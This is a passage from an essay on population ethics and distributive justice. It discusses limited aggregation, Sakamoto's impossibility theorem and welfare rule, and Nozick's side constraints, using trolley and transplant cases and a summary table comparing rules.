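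Chappell and Meissner think this result also applies to a single choice, because giving everyone a minute is worth the same whatever else we do. A defender of limited aggregation can answer that after a million rounds of choosing the minutes, everyone is better off and nobody has a complaint, whereas after a single round, one person has lost a year so that others could have a minute. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the rule a poor guide for a health service, which makes such choices thousands of times.

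Limited aggregation can also give odd results when more people need help. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, describe a choice between saving one person from death and curing 1,001 people of a mild illness. If mild illnesses are irrelevant to a death, we should save the life. Now add ten people with a severe illness to each side. Suppose ten severe illnesses match one death, and a thousand mild illnesses match ten severe ones. On some versions of the view, the severe illnesses added to the mild side now cancel the death, and the 1,001 mild illnesses outweigh the severe illnesses on the other side. We should then let the person die, although we have added the same claims to both sides.

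Bourguignon and Mossé object that a single mild illness decides this case. They compare it with an example by the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which we can save one person's life, or save another's and also cure someone else's sore throat. Many people think we should toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé's explanation is that each of the two people facing death has a fair claim to a 50 per cent chance of living, which no number of sore throats could outweigh. The person facing death in their own example has such a claim too, and one extra mild illness does not justify denying it.

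The philosopher Joe Horton has argued that every version of limited aggregation leads to some reversal of this sort. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* argues that this rules out some versions but not all.

### Two reasonable principles that conflict

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden (2010) described these difficulties more exactly as two "tyrannies". Under the tyranny of aggregation, small gains to many people override one person's great loss, as in the transmitter room. Under the tyranny of non-aggregation, a tiny gain to one person overrides great losses to everybody else, as with leximin. Sakamoto's *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles* (2023, latest version January 2025) shows how hard it is to avoid both.

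Sakamoto's first theorem is that no transitive ranking of outcomes can satisfy minimal non-aggregation, quantitative aggregation and weak Pareto together. A ranking is transitive if, whenever *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*, *x* is at least as good as *z*. Under minimal non-aggregation, a large enough gain to the worst-off person, if that person is poor, outweighs a small enough loss to any number of rich people. Under quantitative aggregation, large enough gains to some fixed number of people outweigh one person's small loss. Under weak Pareto, an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it.

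For example, suppose one poor person's gain of 10 outweighs a loss of 1 to each of any number of rich people. Suppose also that a gain of 2 for each of a hundred people outweighs one person's loss of 1. Finally, suppose a society has one poor person and 3,100 rich ones.

| Stage | Poor person's welfare | Each rich person's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 100 |
| After the poor person gains 10 three times | 40 | 97 |
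| After the poor person loses 1 thirty-one times, and a different hundred rich people gain 2 each time | 9 | 99 |

Each of the three gains is acceptable under the first principle, and each of the thirty-one losses is acceptable under the second. Transitivity then implies that the last stage is at least as good as the first. But everyone is 1 unit worse off in the last stage than in the first, so weak Pareto implies that the last stage is worse.

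One way out is to give up transitivity. Sakamoto notes that Voorhoeve's theory and Scanlon's earlier one do this. We could then say that every step was an improvement without having to say that the end is better than the beginning. But a government that followed such a ranking one step at a time could still reach the last row.

Sakamoto prefers to weaken the second principle, so that the gains must go to a large enough share of the population instead of to a fixed number of people. If the share is a fifth, the rich people in the example would run out after about five losses, long before the poor person was back at the start. This version, called ratio aggregation, is compatible with minimal non-aggregation and weak Pareto for suitable amounts of gain and loss.

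This approach requires giving up replication invariance, the principle that making identical copies of a whole society should not change how we rank its options. If we keep that principle, the conflict returns under standard assumptions. Sakamoto also considers a stronger non-aggregation principle that applies to any worse-off person, poor or not. Together with replication invariance, strong Pareto and equal treatment of everyone, it implies leximin. To see why, suppose a society with one poor person is copied a thousand times. Helping each poor person in turn takes only a little from every rich person, but the rich bear that loss a thousand times. If copying makes no difference, the same large total loss must be acceptable in the original society to help its one poor person.

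Sakamoto's proposed rule adds two terms:

λ × (total welfare relative to the poverty line, for people below it) + (1 − λ) × (average welfare of everyone)

λ lies between 0 and 1. The first term is never positive, because it counts how far people fall below the poverty line as a loss. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the poverty line is 20 units. When one person falls from 100 to 0, the first term drops by 4. If others gain 0.1 each, the second term rises by less than 0.08 however many of them there are, so their gains can't outweigh the loss.

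But the rule can justify a terrible sacrifice if nearly everyone gains a great deal. Sakamoto imagines a country, Omelas, with λ at 0.2 and a poverty line of 0. Under the rule, the outcome is better if one person's welfare falls from 0 to −100 and everyone else's rises from 100 to 200. Sakamoto calls this judgment "morbid" and suggests capping how much anyone's welfare can count, but admits that large gains to well-off people would then be almost worthless.

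Giving up replication invariance has a strange result too. Suppose two identical countries each have one poor person and 99 others, and a plan would take 1 unit from the poor person in each country and give the others 0.4 each. If λ is 0.2 throughout, the rule ranks the plan 0.11 better than doing nothing for either country alone, but 0.09 worse for both together, because it adds up the two poor people's losses but only averages everyone's gains.

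### Rights as limits on action

All these rules rank outcomes, and none of them alone protects the young man in Transplant. He and the five patients have equally strong claims to live, so limited aggregation lets the five outweigh him. A different kind of rule limits what the surgeon may do, whatever the outcome.

Nozick called such limits side constraints. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* illustrates them with a sheriff who could save more innocent people by violating the rights of one. If respecting rights were a goal, the sheriff might have to do this to prevent several worse violations by others. Side constraints forbid it, even if more people then die. As Essential Scholars (2022) explains, if Smith has no right to harm Jones, neither does a large group that Smith belongs to. The number of people in the arena therefore gives them no authority over their victim.

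Explaining why such limits exist is harder. The British philosopher Philippa Foot suggested that killing one person is worse than letting five die. Thomson objects that if a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, a bystander may permissibly turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. The bystander kills one person instead of letting five die, just as the surgeon would.

It seems more promising to say that the surgeon uses the young man, whereas the bystander doesn't need the person on the side track. But Thomson then imagines that the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the one person's body stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs him, yet Thomson thinks a little extra track can't make turning the trolley wrong. People are much more certain that the surgeon must not operate than they are about why.

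Utilitarians find this suspicious. In *The Rights Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) first point out that a real surgeon who killed a patient would risk making people too frightened to see a doctor. They then use a version of the equal-chance argument, in which the six people do not know which of them is healthy. All six would agree to the operation, because it would raise each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. As in Ann's case, this does not justify the decision to the young man, who knows that he is the healthy one.

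In their other argument, killing the young man would provide organs for a million people. Someone who still forbids it seems to care too little about the million, and may also have to forbid a procedure that is certain to save millions but has a tiny chance of killing him. Someone who allows it has to say how many lives are enough, and any exact number looks arbitrary. The second position seems better to most people, and a vague limit can still be justified. But this position needs a rule about what counts towards the limit. If small pleasures count, a large enough crowd could still justify the arena, so a defender of moderate rights also has a reason to accept limited aggregation.

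A right against being killed would protect Richard Parker, the victim in the arena and the person who produces nothing. But Nozick's rights are negative, meaning they forbid certain acts but don't require anyone to help. They forbid a poor society to kill a person who can't work, but not to stop feeding that person. On Nozick's view, a government may not even tax Tom to feed Dick. These rights also don't require anyone to rescue Jones, and they don't determine which of two dying patients a hospital should treat. Protecting both Jones and the young man therefore requires a limit on what people may do to others and a separate rule for deciding whom to help.

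The table applies each rule to four kinds of case. It leaves out fear, grief and other side effects, counts a dead person's welfare as zero, and uses square roots of welfare to give priority to the worse off. In the last column, the victim's welfare falls from 100 to 0 and each spectator's rises from 50 to 50.1.

| Rule | Low output: killing a person who produces nothing | Low conversion: Ann's share of 10 units | Transplant: killing one to save five | Hostile crowd: harming the victim |
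|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | Better if everyone consumes less than 2.72 × *c*₀ | 2 | Better | Better with more than 1,000 spectators |
| Priority | Better if everyone consumes less than 1.65 × *c*₀ | 3.9 | Better | Better with about 1,415 spectators or more |
| Leximin | Worse | 8 | Better | Worse |
| Limited aggregation | Worse in a large society, where each other person gains very little | Depends on how much extra weight Ann's claim has for being worse off | Better | Worse |
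| Nozick's rights | Forbidden, but letting the person starve is not | Depends on who owns the 10 units | Forbidden | Forbidden |
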